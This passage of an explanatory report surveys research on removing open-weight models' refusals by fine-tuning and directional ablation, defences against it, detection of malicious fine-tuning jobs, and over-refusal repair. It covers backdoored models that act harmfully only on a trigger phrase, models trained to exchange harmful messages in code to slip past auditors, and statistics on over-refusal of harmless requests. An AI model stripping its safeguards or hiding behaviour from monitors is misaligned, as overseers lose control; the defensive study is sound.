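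Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Averaged over all the models, the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning scored between 0.76 and 0.84, so an attacker would not have needed to pick the best one. Smaller models sometimes scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were vague and unconvincing. After tampering, they refused about as often as larger models. In a shorter test, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after a harmful fine-tuning attack, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

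Training a model as an assistant had no consistent effect on its resistance to attacks. After attacks, the assistant versions of the Qwen3 models were somewhat less harmful than the base models. The assistant versions of the Llama models were more harmful than their base models, apparently because a better assistant writes better answers, including harmful ones, once its refusals are gone.

Of the five hardened models, the TAR version held up best. After malicious tampering, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, while the undefended model refused 10% and the other four between about 9% and 13%. Its worst-case harmfulness was also 0.12 lower. But TAR also made the model much less capable. Before any attack, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but accuracy rose only to 24%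 when a more lenient grader accepted them.

Damage of that kind could lower a harmfulness score by itself, since a less capable model gives worse instructions. It does not directly explain the extra refusals, so TAR probably made some refusals more durable. The model still failed to refuse 62% of harmful requests after these attacks.

The result was also hard to reproduce. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, using the settings from the original papers. In their tests, TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama 3 8B chat model and had no effect on the other two models. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to between 7% and 9%, which is no better than guessing because the questions have ten options. CTRL's training data and settings seem to have caused the damage in its case,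 because training on the same data without the method did similar damage. Harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70.

Defences did better against a weaker attack that used less training and only a small share of harmful data. This attack brought Qwen3-8B to a harmfulness score of 0.07 with a defence called Booster, tuned against the attack, compared with 0.56 without it. A version of TAR lowered the score of the Llama 3 8B chat model from 0.39 to 0.22. At full strength, the fine-tuning attack still reached at least 0.82 in every case. The difference matters because a provider that sells fine-tuning can cap the length of a job and reject files that are mostly harmful, while a company that publishes its weights can do neither.

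### Attacks that involve no training

TAR and SEAM both assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. But attackers often use fine-tuning to remove refusals rather than to teach the model anything new, and directional ablation can remove refusals without training. Kuo and colleagues tested whether the two defences also resist directional ablation.

They trained TAR and SEAM versions of several small chat models, then removed refusal directions from the weights and measured harmful compliance on three sets of requests. An edit's effect depends on where in the model it is made, so they tried 96 versions of the edit on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results for that model.

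| Test set | Defence | No attack | One edit chosen beforehand | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 77% |

The last column counts a request as answered if any of the 96 edited models answered it. This is realistic for an attacker who has the weights and is willing to try many edits, but it overstates how well a single edit works. By the same measure, the undefended chat model answered between 85% and 97% of the requests, so SEAM made little difference. SEAM's protection comes from gradients that work against harmful training, and directional ablation doesn't trigger it because it involves no training.

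TAR resisted much better. On BeaverTails, one edit chosen beforehand raised harmful compliance by only one point. The evidence is less clear on AdvBench and HarmBench. Before any attack, TAR's version answered 29% of HarmBench requests and the undefended model answered 7%, so the defence itself had weakened some refusals. Kuo and colleagues also give lower figures for TAR elsewhere in the paper, 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, for what appears to be the same full search. TAR's resistance on HarmBench could therefore be strong or weak.

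The same paper introduces abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), named after "abliteration", a common word for directional ablation. Like TAR, ART simulates an attack during training, but its simulated attack removes a refusal direction. Training measures how readily the edited model produces harmful replies and changes the original weights to make those replies less likely. A second loss term preserves the model's other behaviour. ART can also be applied after another defence, and the next table shows harmful compliance on BeaverTails for several combinations on Llama 3.1 8B. A different automatic judge scored these replies, so the figures are not comparable with those above.

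| Defence | After harmful fine-tuning | After directional ablation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against the attack it was trained on but not against fine-tuning. TAR helped more against fine-tuning than against ablation. Using both gave some protection against each, but the model still answered 43% of harmful requests after one attack and 67% after the other. SEAM aims to ruin the attacked model's general ability, which the table doesn't report. Its fine-tuning figure shows only how often that model gave harmful replies.

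### Leaving the knowledge out

A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it learned in pretraining. Someone can remove the refusals by changing the model only a little, and then use all of that knowledge. If pretraining never taught the model dangerous material, removing the refusals doesn't expose any, and the attacker also has to supply it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for some models and filtered out text related to biological threats for others. The filter first checked every document against a list of terms and kept those with fewer than two of them. The strictest version dropped all the rest, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which let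 many of them back in. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for dangerous information without containing it. Always picking the longest answer gives 46% accuracy on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on subjects outside biology did not appear to drop.

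None of these models had been through chat training, so they had no trained refusals to remove. Attackers had to teach the filtered models the missing material. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the defences applied after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also left the filtered models' scores on dangerous topics unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in models that had learned the material.

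This resistance has limits. The attack used less than a thousandth as much text as pretraining, so it still took far less training than building a new model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that, in models trained on proteins instead of text, fine-tuning on the removed data could restore the lost ability almost entirely. The computing needed grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for developers of large models.

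A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, which is a good reason to combine the two, but no defence withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. An attacker who can already find the right paper may not gain much from a model that only repeats its contents, though a more capable model could do much more with it.

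The researchers also tried training models on false information about biological threats, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test. They suspect the models still learned enough about the subject from the false documents to guess well.

### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a similar idea to a model about 400 times larger. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as its open-weight Kimi K3 with much more training after the original pretraining. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the data for a middle stage of training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before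 releasing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills. In the company's test, a model has to take control of real software through a recently disclosed flaw. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Without the cuts, the new training would therefore have added about 57 points, and the cuts prevented about a sixth of that gain.

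This effect is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, probably for at least two reasons. Moonshot made its cuts late, after K3's pretraining had covered the subject in some form. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways to suppress knowledge during pretraining, cites evidence that earlier measures generally survive later fine-tuning better. The subjects also differ. A model can lack particular facts about viruses and still be good at biology homework, but exploiting a flaw in a program takes the same skills as fixing one, and Moonshot wanted to keep those skills.

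Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a modest aim, because a model that solves 81% of cyber tasks can meet it as long as closed models are better, and still be very useful to an attacker.

Moonshot's cuts affect how good the model's help is, while its refusals determine whether users get that help at all. K3.1 Pro's refusals are strict but easy to bypass. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found that the earlier K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without objecting. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro answered only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical,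 biological or cyber attacks, but up to 99.4% once its refusals were bypassed. Such a bypass doesn't restore the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed. Fine-tuning on security data might, but Moonshot's comparison doesn't test this because it covers only models that nobody had tampered with.

### What the defences cost legitimate users

Hardening a model has drawbacks even for users who never try to misuse it. Kuo and colleagues measured two of them on Llama 3.1 8B: loss of accuracy on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and over-refusal on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

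| Defence | General knowledge | Over-refusal, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 0.1% |
| SEAM | 63.0% | 2.6% |
| TAR | 47.4% | 2.4% |

The over-refusal rate of 2.5% is for plainly harmless requests. Models refuse harmless requests that sound alarming far more often, so the increase on those could be much larger. On a small Gemma model, ART raised over-refusal on ordinary requests from 0% to 11% when used alone but lowered it from 13.5% to 5% when applied after TAR, so its effect on over-refusal depends on what came before it.

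Defences against fine-tuning could also do less visible harm to the developer of the shopping assistant, who wants to fine-tune the model to stop refusing questions about coke. TAR trains a model to keep refusing after someone fine-tunes it to comply. SEAM makes a model deteriorate when fine-tuning resembles training on harmful replies, which may include fine-tuning on harmless requests that sound alarming. A defence that worked well could therefore block the developer's repair as well as an attack, or damage the developer's model. Kuo and colleagues did not test this, but their results for SEAM suggest that it is currently too weak to do much to stop attacks or repairs.

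Filtering has a different drawback, because it removes knowledge for everyone. The questions in WMDP-Bio cover viral vectors, for example, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. A model with no knowledge of viral vectors can't help attackers or these researchers use them. Filtering whole documents makes this worse, because it can discard a useful document over a few unwanted passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by filtering individual tokens, and *DETER* reports that this gives a better balance between what a model keeps and loses.

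Defenders looking for flaws to fix need much the same ability that Moonshot reduced, so the reduction affects them too. The company itself argues that open models help organisations check and secure their own software, including old systems that few people review.

Filtered models have an advantage for users who suffer from over-refusal. If a model contains little dangerous knowledge about a subject, its developer has less reason to train it to refuse questions about it, and a customer who loosens its refusals too far does less harm. As O'Brien and colleagues suggest, the provider of a hosted model can also supply the missing knowledge to trusted users by giving the model access to a restricted set of documents. With an open-weight model, a gene-therapy laboratory would have to supply the documents itself or fine-tune the model on the kind of text that the developer removed, which is also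 what an attacker would do.

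## Whether a repair can be told apart from an attack

A well-meaning customer's training data can look like an attacker's. Suppose two customers of a hosted model upload the same file of preference pairs. One runs a shopping assistant and wants it to answer questions about Coke. The other wants a chatbot that helps people buy cocaine. The provider trains the same starting model on each copy, with the same settings and random numbers, and gets two identical models.

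The provider can't tell the honest customer from the dishonest one by examining the file, the training or the finished models, because the two differ only in what they want and what they later do. But the provider may not need to tell them apart. The dishonest customer has gained nothing if the training fixed the over-refusal and kept the warranted refusals. If the training destroyed the warranted refusals, the honest customer's shopping assistant will tell anyone where to buy cocaine, and the provider has good reason to withhold both copies.

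A provider can therefore try to judge a customer's purpose or try to judge what the training did to the model. Identical files defeat only the attempt to judge purpose. Most customers and attackers will not upload identical files anyway, so a difference could show up in any of these places:

| Where to look | When it is available | Who can look |
|---|---|---|
| A single training example | Before training | The customer and the provider |
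| The whole dataset | Before training | The customer and the provider |
| The training objective | Before training | The customer and the provider |
| The change in the weights | After training | Anyone who has the weights from before and after |
| The trained model's behaviour | After training | Anyone who can use the model |
| The customer's identity and later use | Identity before training, use after release | The provider of a hosted model |

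With an open-weight model, the person doing the training is both customer and provider, so nobody else sees the first three.

### Training examples and datasets

Microsoft automatically screens customers' training data and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. Such a screen needs few resources and catches openly harmful files before training starts. However, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, crediting Davies and colleagues, that a harmful job can consist entirely of examples that look harmless individually, so checking each example separately cannot catch every such job.

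Screening also blocks legitimate fine-tuning. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes a job that failed because the check found violence in the training data. The organisation was building a classifier and needed those examples. Microsoft had already allowed it to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission did not cover training. Microsoft does not charge for jobs that fail this way, so the main harms are delay and, if the customer removes the flagged examples, a worse classifier.

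A developer repairing over-refusal is especially at risk of having a training file flagged, because the file has to contain alarming wording. Even ordinary data can trigger a screen. Egler and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool on HelpSteer, a public set of assistant replies, and it flagged 10.75% of the examples. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer whose file OpenAI had rejected as unsafe insisted that it followed every policy and asked what had triggered the block. Another complained that a dataset they had put time and money into was blocked a month later.

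A provider can estimate what training on an example would do, instead of reading it. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compute the change each example would make to a model's weights and compare it with the change unsafe replies would make. They tested this on 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Training on the insecure code is known to make some models give harmful replies on unrelated subjects.

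The result is reported as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. Both figures come from models that had already learned the insecure code, and the comparison used those models' own harmful replies. A provider deciding whether to accept a job would not have the trained model or its replies.

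Reddy and colleagues also used the method to filter Tulu 3, an ordinary public dataset of about 939,000 examples. They removed the 20% whose effect on the weights most resembled that of unsafe replies. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack and kept most of their abilities. The filter is useful to a developer with data to spare, but it would be a harsh way to screen customers' files, because it would flag a fifth of the examples even in a file nobody had tampered with. The examples removed from Tulu 3 included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic word problems, which few customers would expect to have to justify.

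Such a filter could also remove the data needed for a repair. *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model's activations in the direction associated with compliance. Fine-tuning on its 1,000 highest-ranked examples damaged safeguards more than fine-tuning on other methods' selections in most of the settings tested. But a developer who wants a model to stop refusing harmless questions also wants to shift it towards compliance. Answers to harmless requests that sound alarming would probably rank high, and a provider that deleted them would leave the customer with nothing to train on.

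Some patterns are visible only across the whole dataset, such as an unusual instruction repeated in every example or the absence of any refusals. A file with answers to questions about coke and refusals of questions about cocaine is reassuring because training on both should limit the side effects. But a file with only answers isn't evidence of bad intent. The shopping assistant's developer may not have thought of adding refusals, and the provider could suggest them instead of rejecting the job.

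### The training objective and the change in the weights

Repairs and attacks can both use preference training, so a customer's choice of it reveals little about their purpose. The choice can still affect the outcome. In another forum thread, *This fine-tuned model was blocked due to its tendency to produce outputs*, a customer reports fine-tuning GPT-4o on 1,000 examples without trouble. The customer then ran DPO with the same 1,000 replies as preferred and 1,000 others as rejected. The files passed the check before training, so the customer learned of a problem only when OpenAI blocked the finished model. It is unclear from the thread whether the model had become less safe or the test was wrong.

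Once training is over, anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built a method called TRACE on this difference. They first fine-tune reference copies of a model on three kinds of data: helpful answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmful requests, and ordinary chat, mathematics and code. They average the weight changes for the harmful answers to get *C*. They average the changes for the other two kinds, with equal weight for each, to get *N*. For an unknown model, they then find the mixture of *C* and *N* that best matches its weight change *D*:

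*D* ≈ *a* · *C* + *b* · *N*, with *a* and *b* at least 0

score = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If the best match has *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.9, the score is 0.25. The score rises with the share of harmful training but does not equal it.

Bao and colleagues trained 760 models from four families on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples. Within each family, the TRACE score ranked the models almost perfectly by how much harmful data they were trained on, with rank correlations between 0.986 and 0.992. To test whether the score only detected dangerous subjects in the training data, they also trained pairs of models on the same requests in the same order, with one model trained to answer the harmful requests and the other to refuse them. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.988.

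This is good evidence that training a model to comply with harmful requests changes it in detectably different ways from training it to refuse them, even when the requests are the same. But a provider that has the training file could see the difference by reading the replies. TRACE is more useful for a modified open-weight model whose training data is unpublished, if the original model is available for comparison.

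TRACE's score for a repair is harder to predict, because none of its three reference groups consists of answers to alarming but harmless requests. Such answers resemble the harmful group because they reward compliance with alarming wording, and the ordinary group because they do no damage. A provider would need to add known repairs to the references before relying on the score. The choice of references made a large difference in an experiment on models that gave toxic replies only after a trigger phrase. TRACE's AUC was initially 0.232, so it tended to rate the tampered models as more benign than the others. Adding references with the same kind of tampering raised the AUC to 0.721.

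TRACE's tests cover only supervised fine-tuning. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, studied preference training on a Llama model with three billion weights. Some runs reversed the preferences so that the model learned to favour the more harmful reply, and others so that it learned to favour the less helpful one. A classifier given only statistics of the weight changes told the two apart perfectly, but the experiment had only 38 sets of weight changes, and the test used between two and five of each kind. The classifier also failed on changes that Paul made by editing the weights directly, rating every one of them as more normal than any produced by preference training. Those edited models wrote gibberish, so the result doesn't show whether an edit that leaves the model working would also escape detection. Directional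 ablation is an edit of that kind, and a monitor built only on examples of training could miss it.

Another option is to compare activations. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) runs the same prompts through the original and the fine-tuned model and measures how far the activations have moved, after filtering out changes of style. On a Qwen model with half a billion weights, it detected fine-tuning on data in which 1% of the examples gave harmful medical advice, while a method that examined the model's replies found nothing until the share reached 7.5%. Harmless fine-tuning caused no alarm. CANARY worked less well when Bao and colleagues tried it on models with seven or eight billion weights, where its AUC was between 0.66 and 0.73. Part of the drop may come from the kind of training, since they mostly trained a small set of added weights, which Parekh had found makes detection harder.

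A false alarm after training does more harm than one before training, because the customer has already paid for a model and may not get to use it. It is also hard to contest, because a high score on a weight change doesn't identify anything the customer could remove, the way a flagged line in a file does.

### Auditing agents

An investigator who has both the training file and the fine-tuned model can use one to interpret the other. Egler and colleagues gave this task to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with added tools. The agent could read individual training examples or get a summary of the whole file from another model. It could put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models and compare their replies. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to patterns it had noticed in the training data, and write and run code. It used the tools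 in any order and then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would block jobs that scored above some threshold.

The researchers fine-tuned 13 versions of OpenAI's GPT models through the company's own service. Eight of these jobs were attacks from earlier research:

- Two tied harmful compliance to a particular system prompt.
- Two taught the model to exchange harmful messages in code.
- One placed a small number of hostile examples in an ordinary file.
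- Two used insecure software code, in one case with a trigger phrase.
- One used lists of numbers written by a model that already misbehaved.

The five benign jobs covered general instructions, ordinary assistant replies, proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for a total of 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at three false-alarm rates.

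| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus the standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| The same, plus the adapted test instead | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Every tool except the standard test | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
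| Ten audits pooled, with training data and questions | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The main result is 56.2% detection with a 1% false-alarm rate. That rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits of honest jobs, and setting the threshold high enough to avoid it cuts detection to 6.2%. The 100 audits covered only five honest jobs, so the false-alarm rate among thousands of real customers could easily be several times higher.

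Pooling audits made the result steadier. Another agent read ten earlier audits of the same job, did some investigating itself and gave the final score. It caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools.

With the set of tools that reached 56.2%, the agent caught every kind of attack at least some of the time. It worked out both codes from the training examples, used them to question the fine-tuned model, and decoded the harmful replies, although it had much more difficulty with one code than the other. It did worst on the lists of numbers, which contain no visible hint of what a model learns from them. When it flagged a fine-tuning job that used them, its reason was often wrong.

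Some of the high scores for benign jobs had a basis, because the Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent, and the teaching examples did contain exploitable code. Other high scores were mistakes. For example, the agent scored the protein model high because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

None of the five honest jobs was meant to reduce over-refusal, which is the hardest honest case for this kind of auditor. The training file for such a job would be full of alarming requests with helpful answers, and the finished model would refuse less than the original. The agent has not been tested on whether it could recognise that the lost refusals were mistaken, and it would need a clear account of the provider's policy to do so.

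False alarms are more of a problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which ten are attacks. At the headline rates, the agent would flag five or six of the attacks and about 100 jobs from honest customers, so roughly 19 of every 20 flagged customers would be honest. Blocking them all would be hard to defend, but the provider could afford to take a second look. An audit using only the training data and questions to the models cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120.

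In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) have since tried to give auditors better evidence by training a model to describe what fine-tuning has taught it. They make hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known habit, and train one small set of added weights that makes every copy state its habit when asked. They then attach those weights to a model whose training they do not know. In a test on nine models trained to answer harmful requests in code, the method identified the loss of refusals at least once in seven of the models, and in 57.8% of all attempts.

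That figure is not comparable to the earlier agent's similar 56.2%, because each attempt produced five guesses and counted as a success if any was right, and the test included no honest jobs. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false alarms, since a model with none of the habits from the training set tends to report one anyway. A provider could use such a report to decide what to test next, but it would be poor grounds for rejecting a customer.

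*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities that the original and the fine-tuned model assign to the next word across ordinary web text. The words that fine-tuning has made more likely are clues to what it taught. For instance, a model trained on false facts about baking assigns a higher probability to "cake" even in unrelated passages. An agent that received a list of these words identified the subject of the training better than one that could only question the models. The method needs no access to the training file, but identifying the subject of the training doesn't establish its purpose. A repair and an attack might both boost words related to drugs and weapons.

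Better tools also do not guarantee better audits. *AuditBench* (2026), which uses 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that tools often turned up relevant evidence that agents then failed to use. Human experts also struggle. Kocher and colleagues describe a contest in which a team had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and classified only one of them correctly.

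### The customer's identity and later use

A provider can distinguish the two customers with the same file only by who they are and what they do. It can ask for proof of identity, look at an account's history and monitor how people use the finished model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes identifiers that a customer's software can attach to each end user's requests. If OpenAI's monitoring suggests abuse, the company can delay a reply while it runs further checks, or block that end user.

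Identity is weak evidence of purpose, since an honest company can employ a dishonest person and an attacker can use someone else's account. How a customer later uses the model is stronger evidence, but the provider can't notice the dishonest customer until they start asking about cocaine. An end user wrongly suspected of abuse may face only a short delay, but loses the service if the provider blocks access. Rules based on identity also burden customers who cannot easily prove who they are, such as an independent developer with no employer to vouch for them.

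### Testing refusals before and after training

A provider that can't tell a customer's purpose from the data can still measure what the training did. It tests the original and fine-tuned models on the same set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, then compares how often each model complies with the harmful requests and refuses the harmless ones. If compliance with harmful requests jumps, the provider withholds the fine-tuned model, whoever the customer is.

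This test treats the two customers with the same file alike, which is fair because they would receive the same model. It also catches accidental damage. *HyperSafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data raised the rate of harmful replies from under 5% to over 40%. A model trained on Yoon and colleagues' harmless preference pairs, which removed most of a model's refusals, would also fail. A customer whose model fails by accident has done nothing wrong, so the provider should report what changed and suggest a remedy, such as adding refusals to the data, without accusing anyone.

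Providers already run part of this test. Microsoft evaluates a fine-tuned model for harmful replies before the customer can deploy it. A job log in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* shows that OpenAI tested a fine-tuned model's refusals after training. The test broke down three times, and the customer lost the successfully trained model.

The threshold has to allow for chance. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the number in Egler and colleagues' standard test, a model with 4% harmful compliance would answer about 13 and one with 6% would answer about 20. That difference could easily be due to chance. If each model received a different sample of requests, the provider would need nearly 1,900 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size. Using the same requests for both models reduces the number needed. A rise from 4%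 to 85% would be obvious with a few dozen requests.

Tests can also change without the customer's knowledge. In the thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an earlier job with the same data and settings, and the new model failed a safety test that the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this. Publishing the two rates for both models would let a customer see whether the model or the test had changed.

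A more basic objection is that a test covers only the harms its designers thought of. A model might still refuse questions about bombs and fraud but start helping with something no test request mentions. Providers can reduce this risk by testing subjects close to the customer's data, where refusals are most likely to have changed. For the shopping assistant, that means asking many questions about drugs, weapons and stolen goods, including some written after the upload.

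Someone may also train a model to behave well on any ordinary test. In Bao and colleagues' experiment with trigger phrases, the models gave toxic replies to at least 99.7% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of prompts without it. All of them would have passed a before-and-after test that lacked the trigger. In Egler and colleagues' study, an agent using only the standard test caught 0.6% of attacks with no false alarms. When it could also read the training data and question both models, it caught 1.9%. Replacing the standard test with one adapted to the training data raised this to 45.3%. A provider with access to the training data should therefore use it to design the test, though this helps less when the data contains no visible clue.

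All of this assumes that somebody runs the test, but people who modify an open-weight model need not measure anything or tell anyone. Hosted fine-tuning may also become less common. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide. Customers who want to change a model's refusals will have to find another provider or work with open weights. A website that distributes modified models could test them or compare their weights with the originals before listing them, but it could not check models that their owners keep on private machines.

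## Methods that reduce over-refusal and keep warranted refusals

A provider that tests refusals before and after fine-tuning needs to know what a good result looks like. Calibrated de-refusal supplies a definition. Let *θ* stand for the model's weights, *θ*₀ for the weights before the repair, *O* for the over-refusal rate and *H* for the harmful compliance rate. The repair tries to

minimise *O*(*θ*), subject to *H*(*θ*) ≤ *H*(*θ*₀) + *ε*

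The allowance *ε* covers chance variation and any small loss the developer will accept. Developers usually also want general ability to remain unchanged. Someone who wants a model without safeguards can use the same training method and harmless examples but drop the condition on *H*.

To keep warranted refusals, a developer needs harmful requests. The developer can include them in the training data with refusals as the desired replies, or use them to find a direction that an edit must leave unchanged, as Wang and colleagues do with their orthogonalized false-refusal vectors. The developer also has to report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests.

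Chen and colleagues measured the effect of weakening the condition. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 200 harmful requests paired with refusals, and on 100 alarming but harmless requests and 200 ordinary requests paired with answers. Then they repeated the training with less weight on the harmful examples. JailbreakBench is a set of 100 harmful requests, and the last column combines four other sets.

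| Weight on harmful examples | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, OKTest | Harmful compliance, JailbreakBench | Harmful compliance, 516 other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 7.7% | 4% | 2.1% |
| 0.75 | 32.4% | 4.0% | 9% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 31.4% | 3.3% | 14% | 12.2% |

Halving the weight reduced over-refusal by two to four points but raised harmful compliance by ten, which is a poor trade for an honest developer but acceptable to an attacker. Chen and colleagues did not try a weight of zero, but Yoon and colleagues did something similar when they used preference training on harmless requests alone, which took a newer Llama model to 87.3% harmful compliance.

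### GOAL

Chen and colleagues' method, GOAL (gradient orthogonalization with contrastive learning), keeps the harmful examples at full weight and changes what the model learns from the alarming but harmless ones.

Before training, the researchers compute a gradient for each harmful request paired with a refusal. They then apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the few directions that account for most of a set of vectors. The share that the top *k* directions account for is

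share = (*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ₖ²) / (*σ*₁² + … + *σ*ᵣ²)

Each *σ* measures how much of the gradients lies along one direction, and *r* is the total number of directions. In Llama 2 7B, ten directions accounted for 78% of the harmful examples' gradients. The figure was 57% when the researchers paired the same refusals with ordinary requests, and 29% when they paired those requests with helpful answers instead. So the similar wording of refusals explains only part of the concentration.

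Let the columns of *V* be those ten directions, and let *P* = *VV*ᵀ, which picks out the part of a gradient that lies along them. For each alarming but harmless request with a helpful answer, GOAL replaces the gradient *g* with

*g̃* = *g* − *Pg*

The method uses the same arithmetic as directional ablation but applies it to a training update instead of an activation. It leaves gradients for harmful and ordinary requests unchanged.

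Part of the update that teaches the model to answer is removed because it can also make a refusal of the same request more likely. Suppose the removed part lies along one direction, where the gradient for the helpful answer has a component of 2 and the gradient for the refusal has a component of 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, following the answer's component lowers the answer's loss by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 and the refusal's loss by 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. Both replies become more likely, but the refusal gains more. Across three models, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in 70% to 76% of the harmless requests they checked. The rest of the gradient still makes the answer more likely.

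The subtraction also protects warranted refusals. The ten directions account for 82% to 89% of the averaged harmful gradient's squared length. With those directions removed, a small step on a harmless example can affect refusals of harmful requests only through the remaining 11% to 18%.

GOAL's other component acts on activations. In Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from alarming but harmless ones fairly well at layer 13 (an AUC of 0.858), but much less well at layer 29 (0.678). To keep the groups apart, the researchers add a contrastive loss at the final layer:

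*C* = average of log(1 + Σ exp(*γa*(*s* − *m*)) · Σ exp(−*γa′*(*s′* − 1 + *m*)))

Here *s* is the cosine similarity between a request and one from the other group, and *s′* is its similarity to one from its own group. With *m* at 0.25, the loss aims for similarities below 0.25 across groups and above 0.75 within them. The factors *a* and *a′* give more weight to pairs that are far from those targets, and *γ* sets how sharply the loss reacts. The full update adds the two components:

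update = average of *g̃* + *λ*∇*C*

where *λ* sets the weight of the contrastive part, and *g̃* equals *g* for the harmful and ordinary examples.

The next table shows each model's figures before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, and after GOAL. The training data included some OR-Bench-Hard requests, but none of those used in the test, and nothing from OKTest.

| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal, OKTest | Harmful compliance, 516 requests | General knowledge (MMLU) |
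|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 37.8 → 41.9 → 29.9% | 36.0 → 25.3 → 12.7% | 2.5 → 2.3 → 1.2% | 50.6 → 50.2 → 50.6% |
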